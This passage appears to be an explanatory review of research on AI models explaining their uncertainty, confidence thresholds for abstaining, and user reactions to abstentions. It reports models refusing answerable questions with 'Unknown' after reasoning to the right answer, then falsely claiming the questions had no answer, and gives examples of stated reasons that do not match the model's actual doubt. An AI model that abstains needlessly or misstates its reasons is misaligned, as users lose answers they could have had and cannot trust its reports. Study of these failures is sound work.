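In the third step, the model receives the three highest-ranked pairs with their labels and three worked examples. It states its verdict and then explains how the pairs affect its confidence. The resident might read: "The claim is probably true. The police figure supports it, but the hospital figure contradicts both the claim and the police, which makes me less sure."

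A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it cuts the weight of every word outside the chosen phrases to a hundredth of its value, then rescales the weights. To choose these heads, the researchers switched off each head in turn and measured how much the entropy changed.

CLUE needs no extra training and added about two seconds to the 15 seconds the model took to write an explanation. But it needs access to the model's internal workings, so only the provider could run it on a closed commercial model.

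CLUE would miss part of the speed-limit problem. If the resident added the council's report, CLUE would probably pair the report's "drop of a third" with the claim and label them as agreeing, although the report covers only the first of the two years. Sun and colleagues designed CLUE for doubt caused by conflicting evidence. They acknowledge that a model can also be unsure because it lacks knowledge, evidence is missing, or the documents contradict what it learned in training.

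### Does the explanation match the model's doubt?

An explanation of doubt is faithful if it names what made the model unsure. To test this, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the claims and documents. They measured how much each inserted word changed the entropy and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Faithful explanations should more often mention the words that changed the entropy a lot. The score is a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means explanations mention influential and uninfluential words equally often.

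The test used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, 600 health claims, and 600 claims from fact-checking websites. For comparison, each model also had to find the important phrases and explain its uncertainty without help. These explanations averaged −0.094, so they tended to mention the words that mattered less. CLUE raised the average to 0.027, and to 0.062 with attention steering.

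The improvement is real but small. A correlation of 0.062 accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in how much the inserted words changed the entropy. With steering, four of the six combinations of model and dataset had scores clearly above zero.

The choice of model may matter more than the method. On the health claims, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.12 without CLUE and 0.18 with steering. The best of the three ordinary models scored 0.033 with steering on the same kind of claims. One small reasoning model is weak evidence, but stronger models may well write more faithful reasons without methods like CLUE.

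Even with steering, the models' explanations also covered only 15% to 44% of the phrase pairs CLUE gave them, depending on the model and dataset. Some pairs were of little use anyway. Of the 150 the researchers inspected, 35 contained an incomplete or unclear phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those errors reached the final explanations.

A more basic weakness is that CLUE selects phrases by their importance to the verdict, without using the entropy from the first step. The model also writes its explanation without the entropy figure, so it has to infer from the phrases and their labels how they affected its confidence. The steered version comes closer to the goal because it uses heads that affect the entropy, but it still starts from the same phrases.

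#### Readers' preferences

Twelve people each judged ten claims, ranking the three kinds of explanation on helpfulness, consistency, coverage, lack of repetition and overall quality. Sun and colleagues report that the participants ranked a CLUE explanation first 67% to 78% of the time, against 24% to 34% for the unaided explanations.

These results show at most a slight preference for CLUE. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would have put one of them first about 67% of the time. Readers did so 68% of the time for overall quality. The preference was somewhat clearer for helpfulness (73%) and lack of repetition (76%). On helpfulness, where a rank of 1 is best, the two versions of CLUE averaged 1.87 and 1.89, and the unaided explanations averaged 2.03. The readers also disagreed with one another, and 16 of the 20 agreement scores were below 0.1 on a scale where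 1 means full agreement.

### A test with 208 users

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, then tested whether explaining an AI's uncertainty helps people decide when to rely on it. The study recruited 208 people online, and each assessed eight claims. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

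One group also saw a CLUE explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Another saw an explanation that summarised or quoted the evidence for the verdict. The third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
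| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

The results do not support the researchers' expectations that uncertainty explanations would be more useful than verdict explanations and would reduce overreliance. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. People who saw uncertainty explanations used wrong verdicts least often, but they also used right ones least often, so any effect looks more like general caution than better judgement. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

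At the end, both groups that saw explanations still rated them as more helpful than the third group rated the bare restatement. But in the ratings for each claim, only the verdict explanations were rated significantly more useful than the restatement.

#### The evidence mattered most

All three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, probably because they read the documents. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8% and the AI's certainty in 31.0%. Only three people never opened a document. In earlier experiments, people opened an AI's links much less often. In this experiment, the documents opened on the same screen, which made checking much easier, and the researchers had told participants to use only the information provided.

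The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. People who got no explanation opened more documents but did about as well. An explanation may therefore save readers effort, at least when the documents are short and the explanation quotes them fairly. With long documents, a misleading selection of quotes would be harder to notice. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the evidence less. The correlations were small, but they suggest that the people most likely to accept a bad explanation are also less likely to check it.

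Explanations could also help people find errors. One participant said they could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading its explanations. This works only if people can compare the explanation with the evidence.

#### Why explanations of doubt can confuse

Some participants found the uncertainty explanations hard to follow, and one described the AI as "very contradictory and confused". An example from the study shows how this could happen. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged the claim false with 31% certainty and gave three reasons for that figure.

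- A headline in the first document denied that a professor had made this claim, which increased the AI's certainty.
- Words from the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", matched the claim, which reduced its certainty.
- The words "expended to" matched "invested in building", which also reduced its certainty.

The AI used one headline as evidence for both sides. In its second reason, it treated part of the headline as agreement because it left out the opening "No". Its third reason showed only that two texts mention the same subject. The verdict explanation was much clearer. It explained that the claim came from a misleading quotation, and that the original passage went on to say a windmill on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it.

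The form of the explanation also makes it harder to follow, because readers have to work out whether a passage supports the claim and then whether it supports the AI's verdict on the claim. When the verdict is "false", evidence for the claim makes the AI less certain. A simpler explanation could list the evidence for and against the claim and then describe the remaining conflict.

The certainty score was another likely source of confusion, and explaining a score helps little if users do not know what it means. The researchers calculated it from entropy, so 31% was not the probability that the verdict was right. (The most likely of three verdicts always has a probability of at least a third.) A participant who took it as a probability would have concluded that the AI was probably wrong, although it was right.

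These problems are faults in one system, and better explanations of doubt might work better. However, the researchers had already lightly edited the texts to make their structure consistent and ensure that they explained the certainty score. An automatic system's explanations would not have that editing.

### Combining confidence with explanations

A system can also show a confidence score and separately explain its prediction. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) tested this combination with 112 people, who guessed whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year from eight facts such as age, education and occupation. They made a first guess, saw some information from a model, and gave a final answer. The model, a simple classifier, was right on 75% of the chosen cases.

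One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence. A third saw both, plus how often the model correctly identified people in each salary group. The fourth saw all of this, plus charts of which facts had influenced the prediction.

The three groups that saw the model's confidence ended up significantly more accurate than the model, while the group that saw only predictions did not. Explanations did not improve accuracy further. People mainly benefited when they were unsure and the model was confident. This is only moderate evidence for showing confidence, because the third and fourth groups had made better guesses before they saw anything from the model.

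The explanations did improve people's understanding of the model. When asked which fact had most influenced a particular prediction, 64.3% of those who had seen the charts answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. Those who had seen the charts were also better at predicting what the model would do and which changes would alter its prediction. But they were no better at recognising when it was wrong, which is the more important skill for someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

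The charts explained the prediction, so they were more like the verdict explanations in the fact-checking study than reasons for doubt. The success rate for each salary group was closer to a reason for doubt because it showed where the model was weak, and it changed people's behaviour. The model had correctly identified 91% of the lower earners but did much worse with higher earners. When the model was confident and people were unsure, those who had seen these rates switched to its prediction 89% of the time if it predicted a low salary and 41% of the time if it predicted a high one. Those who saw only the confidence score switched 60% of the time for low predictions and 57% for high ones. The success rates did not make people's final answers more accurate overall, but the change in behaviour shows that users can act on a specific warning about the kind of case they are judging.

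### When a convincing reason is the wrong one

To explain its doubt faithfully, a model must name the right cause as well as match its hedge to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that extra training brought a model's hedges broadly into line with how much its repeated answers varied, whereas telling the model to hedge did not. A model trained this way could still give the wrong reason for its doubt.

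Suppose the assistant says it is unsure about the mayor's claim because the police and hospital records conflict. A developer could test this explanation by removing the hospital records and measuring the entropy again. If the entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.23, the hospital figure was a large part of the cause. If it stayed near 0.97, something else made the model unsure, which might be the word "cut", for example, since a drop in injuries after the new limit does not prove that the limit caused it.

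The wrong explanation of why the model is unsure could mislead the resident about what would settle the question. If the model is unsure about cause and effect, for example, matching the police and hospital records would not reduce its uncertainty.

A model's stated reasons may be least reliable when it is unsure, which is when users most need them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that models tended to be less certain of answers that depended less faithfully on their stated reasoning, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. This does not show that doubt causes unfaithful reasoning, and part of the link could come from the measure, since an almost certain answer can depend only slightly on anything unstated. The link is still a reason to be wary when a model gives a fluent explanation of why it is unsure.

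Faithfulness is also difficult to measure. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the CLUE study, describes an experiment with six tests of whether a model's step-by-step reasoning is faithful. Training a model to do better on one test often failed to improve its results on others, which suggests that the tests measure different things. Sun concludes that a single test can mislead. This concern applies to CLUE, whose evidence of faithfulness comes from one test that its developers devised.

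#### Reading the kind of doubt from inside the model

A newer approach tries to find the reason for the model's doubt in its internal states instead of asking the model to write it. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) look for four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they take one set of words that express the doubt and another that express the corresponding certainty. They find the direction in the model's internal states that makes each set more likely, then subtract the certainty direction from the doubt direction. As the model writes, they measure how closely its state at each word matches the resulting direction for each kind of doubt.

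Combining this measure with the entropy of the model's word choices gives one score for each answer. Across three open reasoning models, the score separated right from wrong answers slightly better than existing methods, with an average AUROC of 0.71 against 0.70 for the next best. Changing the models' internal states along these directions could make a model hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions influence its behaviour. A written explanation, by contrast, may have no connection to what caused the doubt.

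This does not yet show that the method identifies the right reason. When a model was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, it answered that Shakespeare never specified this, and the method labelled those words as missing information. The label is sensible, but it may reflect the sentence's topic rather than doubt in the model, which could be highly confident that Shakespeare left the matter open. Braun and colleagues tested whether their score predicts errors, but predicting errors well does not show that the labels for the four kinds of doubt are correct. The method also cannot show the resident which two documents conflict. A system could use the method to check whether a written explanation names the right kind of doubt.

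A system could also use the reason for a model's uncertainty to choose what to show. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule for doing this with classifiers. If similar cases in the training data have different outcomes, the system shows a similar case that had a different result. If the training data contains too few similar cases, the system reports the lack of data and withholds the usual explanation, which would be unreliable. They tested how stable the explanations were, not whether users found them helpful. But the rule is consistent with the survey of prescribers, many of whom wanted only the patient's data when the AI had little data on similar patients.

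## Deciding that the evidence supports no conclusion

A system that withholds an answer needs a rule for when to do so, and its users need to know why it did. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards body NIST, gives an official version of this requirement. Three of its principles are that a system should give explanations, that the explanations should make sense to the people who receive them, and that they should correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

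Phillips and colleagues describe two cases in which a program that identifies bird species should decline to name a species and explain why. If a user uploads a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a blurry bird, it should report that it found a bird but that the image quality is too low to identify it.

The principle does not specify how much confidence is enough. It is also harder to apply to a chatbot, which takes questions on any subject and so has no clear equivalent of the apple.

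### Why there may be no answer

An assistant could have at least six reasons for not answering a question about the town's speed limit, and each calls for a different reply.

| Problem | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | Complete records exist, but the assistant has not seen them | Where to find the records |
| Evidence is missing | No report covers the second year | What is missing and who might have it |
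| Evidence conflicts | Police records show a drop of 35%, hospital records 10% | Both figures and why they might differ |
| The premise is false | "Why did injuries rise after the change?" | A correction: injuries fell |
| The question is underspecified | "Did the new limit work?" | A question: did it reduce injuries, speeds or traffic? |
| Nobody knows | "Exactly how many people would have been hurt under the old limit?" | Why no record can show this, perhaps with an estimate |

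More searching helps when the assistant has not seen the right document, but wastes time when nobody knows the answer. If the assistant says only "I can't answer that", the resident can't tell which is the case.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list. It separates questions whose intent is unclear from questions that lack a necessary detail, and adds subjective questions and questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training. In one example, a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight. A good assistant could ask for the weight or explain how to multiply it by five, which would be more useful than "I don't know".

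People often seem to leave out such details. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of indoor spaces and wrote 500 questions for a household robot. The researchers judged that 32.4% of the questions lacked information the robot would need. The share may differ for chatbots, but a system that assumes every question has an answer will make many avoidable mistakes.

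### The threshold rule

When a system has a possible answer but is unsure of it, the decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores minus c. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average score for giving it is:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × c = (1 + c)q − c

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when q is greater than c/(1 + c), so the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds that threshold.

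If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. The system should then withhold an answer with an 80% chance of being right, because giving it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess.

The threshold should rise with the stakes. A resident who is curious about the mayor's claim might accept a c of 1, while a journalist about to publish an article on it might want 9. For a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, c could be 99, which gives a threshold of 99%.

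Developers can also choose a confidence threshold first and derive the penalty for mistakes from it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (they print 2, which does not match their formula). They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm from a mistake, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Stating the threshold at least lets everyone see which standard the system is supposed to meet.

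The value of abstaining depends on whether someone else can help and how harmful a delay would be. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −c and abstaining a, the assistant should answer only when its confidence exceeds (a + c)/(1 + c). Suppose c is 9. If a specialist can take over at once, abstaining might be worth 0.5, which puts the threshold at 95%. If nobody else can help and delay is harmful, abstaining might be worth −0.5, which puts it at 85%. An assistant that is 90% confident could therefore be right to abstain in a hospital with a pharmacist on duty and to answer in a remote clinic.

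### Coverage against error

A higher threshold reduces errors but also coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant receives 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the other 10.

| Answers only above | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
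| 0% | 100 | 77 | 23 | 23% | 54 | −130 |
| 50% | 90 | 74 | 16 | 18% | 58 | −70 |
| 75% | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% | 54 | −10 |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 20 |

The 50% threshold gives the best score when the penalty c is 1, and the 90% threshold does when c is 9. With the higher penalty, the other three policies do worse than never answering. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% loses 36 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones, which would annoy someone with a low-stakes question.

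The error rate at the 90% threshold is 5%, not 10%, because the threshold is the minimum confidence for each answer and most answers are above it.

The choice of the penalty c can also change how good a real model looks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the net score from Artificial Analysis with 67. Each wrong answer cancels a right one in that score, so c is 1. With a c of 9, the same replies would score about −29, which is worse than abstaining on everything. The model might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

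The simulation by Yona and colleagues showed that how much coverage a system must give up depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced wrong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, while losing unusually few right ones. Their most cautious model answered 8.9% of the problems wrongly, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to get answers right, and it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer. If the ordinary model attempted every problem, it solved about 21% and the cautious one about 18%, which means about two thirds of the cautious model's answers were right. The loss may have been small because the ordinary model had few right answers to lose, and because a failed proof or calculation often leaves signs of trouble that a misremembered date does not.

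The trade-off was less favourable in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models to follow an accuracy target that the user writes in the prompt. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Users could therefore make the model more careful by setting a higher target, but its accuracy still fell short of 90% when they asked for that.

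### When the threshold fails

The rule assumes that confidence matches accuracy. Suppose the assistant in the table is overconfident and also gives 95% confidence to the 30 answers that are right only 80% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it now answers 70 questions and gets eight wrong. If c is 9, its score falls from 20 to −10, so the user would be better off if it never answered. If it were instead underconfident and gave only 85% to its 40 best answers, it would answer nothing and score zero.

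A model can pass a general check and still fail on a particular kind of question. In one study, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. Their larger model fell short by only 0.1 percentage points when they pooled the questions from all eight tests, but by 37 points on obscure factual questions alone.

A model must also act on its confidence, which current methods do not guarantee. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the model got 63.7% right. The researchers then added an option to abstain, told the model to be "better safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did.

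GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to only 69.1%, compared with about 63.7% if it had abstained at random. Abstaining removed 33.7 percentage points of right answers and 22.9 points of wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

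The model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.90), much better than its decisions to answer or abstain suggest. But the model applied no sharp threshold. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and ten more points of confidence made it only about 12 points less likely to abstain. A developer with access to these probabilities could probably do better by applying a fixed threshold outside the model.

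Confidence did influence the decision to abstain. When Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. But the model largely failed to follow the first wording of their instruction to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 rewordings they then tested, 13 made the model abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

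#### Low confidence is not a verdict on the evidence

Even a perfect confidence threshold would only show when an answer is too likely to be wrong, not whether the evidence is insufficient. For example, a weak model may have low confidence in an injury total because it adds badly, even when all the monthly figures are on the page. Because the evidence is sufficient, a calculator would help more than another document.

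A model may also be highly confident even when the evidence is insufficient, because it has filled a gap with an assumption, for example that injuries in the second year followed the same pattern as in the first. The system therefore needs to judge separately whether the evidence is sufficient and whether its answer is likely to be right.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to check what information they have and write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before trying to solve a problem. A model that writes "unanswerable" must then stop and explain that it cannot answer. This suits questions with an obvious missing premise, but it is less suitable for research questions, where the gap may become apparent only after the system has read several documents. A fact-checking system would therefore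 need to repeat the check as it searches.

### How a fact-checker reaches "not enough evidence"

An automated fact-checking system typically starts by searching for documents related to the claim. It then decides whether the passages it found support the claim, refute it or do neither, which is often labeled "neutral". If no passage supports or refutes the claim, the system reports that there is not enough evidence. Some systems compare the claim with each passage separately and combine the results, while others give a language model all the passages and ask it to choose a verdict from a list.

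How the system combines passages matters when they conflict. Suppose it gives the police record a 90% probability of supporting the mayor's claim, 5% of refuting it and 5% of being neutral, and gives the hospital record 5%, 90% and 5%. The averages are 47.5% for "supports", 47.5% for "refutes" and 5% for "neutral". A system that picks the highest average would have to break a tie between true and false, even though it has strong evidence for both. By contrast, if both documents were irrelevant, "neutral" might average 90%.

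A separate verdict for conflicting evidence, like the one in the AVeriTeC collection of claims, avoids this problem. The system can assign this verdict when at least one good passage supports the claim and another refutes it. It should first check that the passages are about the same thing, since two figures for different years do not contradict each other.

A verdict of "not enough evidence" applies only to what the system found. A poor search and a real gap in the records produce the same verdict, so the reply should list where the system looked. Finding nothing can also be informative. If the mayor claims that the council voted on the speed limit in March, and the complete minutes for March mention no vote, the claim is probably false. If the system searched only news articles, finding no mention of a vote is much weaker evidence against the claim.

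The comparison step can also go wrong, because programs that sort pairs of texts into "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" tend to choose "neutral" too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention this bias in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, where they use such a program to analyse models' reasoning. A fact-checking system built on one could report that evidence is missing when the supplied documents contain it. Developers need to test the system on claims that the documents settle as well as on claims that they do not.

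### Whether models recognise unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* is the broadest test of this ability. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled 20, with more than 35,000 questions. Some questions cover subjects such as medicine and moral dilemmas. Others are mathematics and science problems with the background removed, leaving only the final question. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and abstentions could include stating a caveat or giving a partial answer. The model was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

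The researchers tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody knows the answer to, but close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. This difference makes sense, because a question about an unsolved mystery often resembles others that people call unsolved in the model's training data, while a medical question with one missing symptom looks much like a complete one. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were hardly better at abstaining than the smallest.

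#### Reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues expected that reasoning might help models detect missing information, so they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, it got more answerable problems right, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was left out of the final answer, and sometimes the model invented the missing background.

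The comparison includes only two pairs of models, and the researchers forced a final answer after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning also had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1. The result is therefore better evidence about a common way of training reasoning models than about reasoning itself. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall with little increase in unnecessary abstentions, so some of the failure came from a lack of instructions about what the user wanted.

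Work from 2026 supports this. *PhantomBench*, which tests models on concepts that do not exist, describes the result on reasoning models as consistent with recent research. Gu and colleagues found that the models they tested solved most complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information. They also had a language model check the reasoning for whether the tested model had noticed that information was missing. After ordinary training on such problems, a reasoning version of Qwen3 noticed 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time. With the "answerable or unanswerable" step, models almost always abstained once they had noticed.

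Wu and colleagues found even larger failures on questions about videos of indoor spaces, and their results show how much the failures depend on the kind of problem.

| | All types | Information unavailable | Several objects fit the description | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 86.3% | 4.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 51.9% | 3.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
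| Humans | 91.2% | 99.1% | 88.6% | 94.2% |

The figures are the percentages of unanswerable questions that each model abstained on. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually abstained when asked something the video could not show, such as who had put a vase on a table. But when it was asked what was on "the white cabinet" and there were several white cabinets, it nearly always picked one. That is sometimes a reasonable guess at what the user meant, and saying which cabinet it had chosen would remove most of the harm. Describing the material of a teddy bear that isn't in the video is less excusable.

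All of these models now have successors, and there appears to be no published run of *AbstentionBench* on Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest models' results on factual recall can't substitute for one, because those questions have known answers. They test whether a model recognises that it lacks the answer, not whether it notices a false premise or a missing detail.

### Abstaining on questions that have an answer

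A system can also report insufficient evidence when the evidence is sufficient. Ling and colleagues gave models a set of statements and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. This resembles checking a claim against documents, except that the statements always contained enough information to decide. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, three current low-cost models chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on a set of formal logic problems, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

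Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions that models had answered with "Unknown," this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models had abstained because of a bias, not because they were unable to answer.

That is only partly convincing. If the models could reliably answer some questions and guessed on the rest, 66% would mean that they could reliably answer about a third. Under the threshold rule, 66% is high enough to answer when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, but too low when the penalty is nine times the reward. Abstaining on these questions would therefore be sensible in a pharmacy but not in a quiz. The instructions mentioned no penalty, so the models had no information about which case applied.

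Better evidence of a fault in the reasoning is that in 40.6% of the unnecessary abstentions, the model had reached the correct answer in its reasoning before it chose "Unknown". Gu and colleagues found the opposite error, in which models noticed that information was missing but answered anyway. In both cases, the final reply did not follow from the reasoning.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose these almost as often as "Unknown". The researchers argue that the extra option itself triggers abstention. But one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty", so it may have inferred what the third option was for. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, which suggests that uncertainty played a part. They chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer.

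The problem was much smaller in multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science and medicine, where the models chose "Unknown" for at most 7.4% of the questions. In a family of open models, it also shrank as the models got larger. It is therefore most likely to affect cheap systems that sort claims into true, false and unknown, such as a fact-checker that a company might build to process thousands of claims.

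The models' explanations for these abstentions were worse than the abstentions. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't answer or because the question had no answer. The models gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. A resident told this about the mayor's claim would look for more records when the ones already on the screen were enough.

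## How people react when the AI gives no answer

An abstention does little good if it sends the user to a less careful source. Studies from 2026 report conflicting reactions to abstentions. In the rating experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants liked abstentions less than wrong answers. In an experiment on financial decisions, people who considered themselves experts took more of an AI's advice if it had sometimes withheld advice. Many professionals who used a World Bank research assistant said they were glad to be told "I don't know".

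### Rating a reply that gives no answer

Nahar and colleagues also varied how often the AI abstained. Each participant read an AI's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. For one group, the AI answered every question. For the others, it abstained on two or four, saying "I'm unable to answer that question". About half of the people who saw abstentions also got a short reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers the AI did give were hallucinations.

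When the AI declined to answer without giving a reason, satisfaction averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The published averages imply scores of about 3.0 for hallucinations and 3.75 for correct answers.

The participants preferred hallucinations to no answer without being told which answers were false. The averages imply that they rated the accuracy of hallucinations at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct answers. A typical hallucination therefore seemed fairly accurate to them, and they preferred an answer that might well be right to no answer. The experiment can't show whether they would still prefer a hallucination if they knew it was wrong.

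The questions came from TruthfulQA, a published test that supplies a reference answer to each one, so abstaining was never the right conclusion. The researchers also assigned the reasons for abstaining without regard to the evidence. Anyone who knew the answer, or suspected that it was easy to look up, had good reason to give a low rating. The question about the mayor's claim is different because the police and hospital records conflict, and an assistant that reports this tells the resident something useful. Nahar and colleagues measured reactions to unnecessary abstentions, and people may be more forgiving when the evidence is insufficient.

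#### Reasons helped when abstentions were rare

When the AI abstained twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Whether the reason was missing or conflicting information made no difference.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for a system that often fails to answer. Repetition may be part of the cause, since people who saw two abstentions read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice in the same words, which could make it sound like a stock excuse. The benefit might last longer if the system named the conflicting records each time, but the experiment did not include reasons that specific.

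Even 1.91 is far below the score for hallucinations. Across all 18 replies, people who saw two explained abstentions gave an average rating of 3.21, compared with 3.38 from people whose AI always answered. The other 16 replies must have averaged about 3.37, so the two abstentions account for nearly all of this gap, and abstaining did not make people like the remaining answers less.

Abstaining did not measurably harm participants' opinion of the AI as a whole either. At the end, they rated how competent, trustworthy and useful the system was and whether they would use it again, and the five groups did not differ significantly. A company that looks only at ratings of single replies could therefore overestimate how much abstaining hurts users' opinion of its AI. However, 18 questions in one sitting are a poor guide to how people would feel after months of use.

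#### No extra credit for the other answers

An AI that sometimes admitted it could not answer did not seem more believable when it did answer. People rated its answers as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the AI that always answered.

Nahar and colleagues interpret this as users failing to recognise caution as a sign of good judgement. But users would have been wrong to give the AI extra credit for abstaining in this experiment, since half of the answers were false whether or not it abstained. If a real system abstained mainly when it would have been wrong, its remaining answers would be more reliable, and users who checked some of them could learn this over time.

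#### People who dislike uncertainty

Some people want a definite answer more than others do, a trait psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. Participants rated themselves on six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was just under two points whatever their need for closure, although the researchers had expected people with a high need to be especially dissatisfied with abstentions.

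The trait did affect their view of the whole system. People one standard deviation above average on it rated the AI that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at spotting hallucinations, rating correct answers only 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people one standard deviation below average. So the users who would be happiest with an AI that always answers are also somewhat less likely to notice when it is wrong, which is a good reason not to let it guess more often for them.

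### When the AI sometimes withholds advice

People who give an AI a low rating may still take its advice later. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people were more or less willing to take an AI's advice after it had abstained. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 600 people and excluded those who failed checks, such as a question about the instructions, which left 455.

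Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. They chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their mind. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The AI gave one group advice on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. The second group had been told in the instructions that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

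| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
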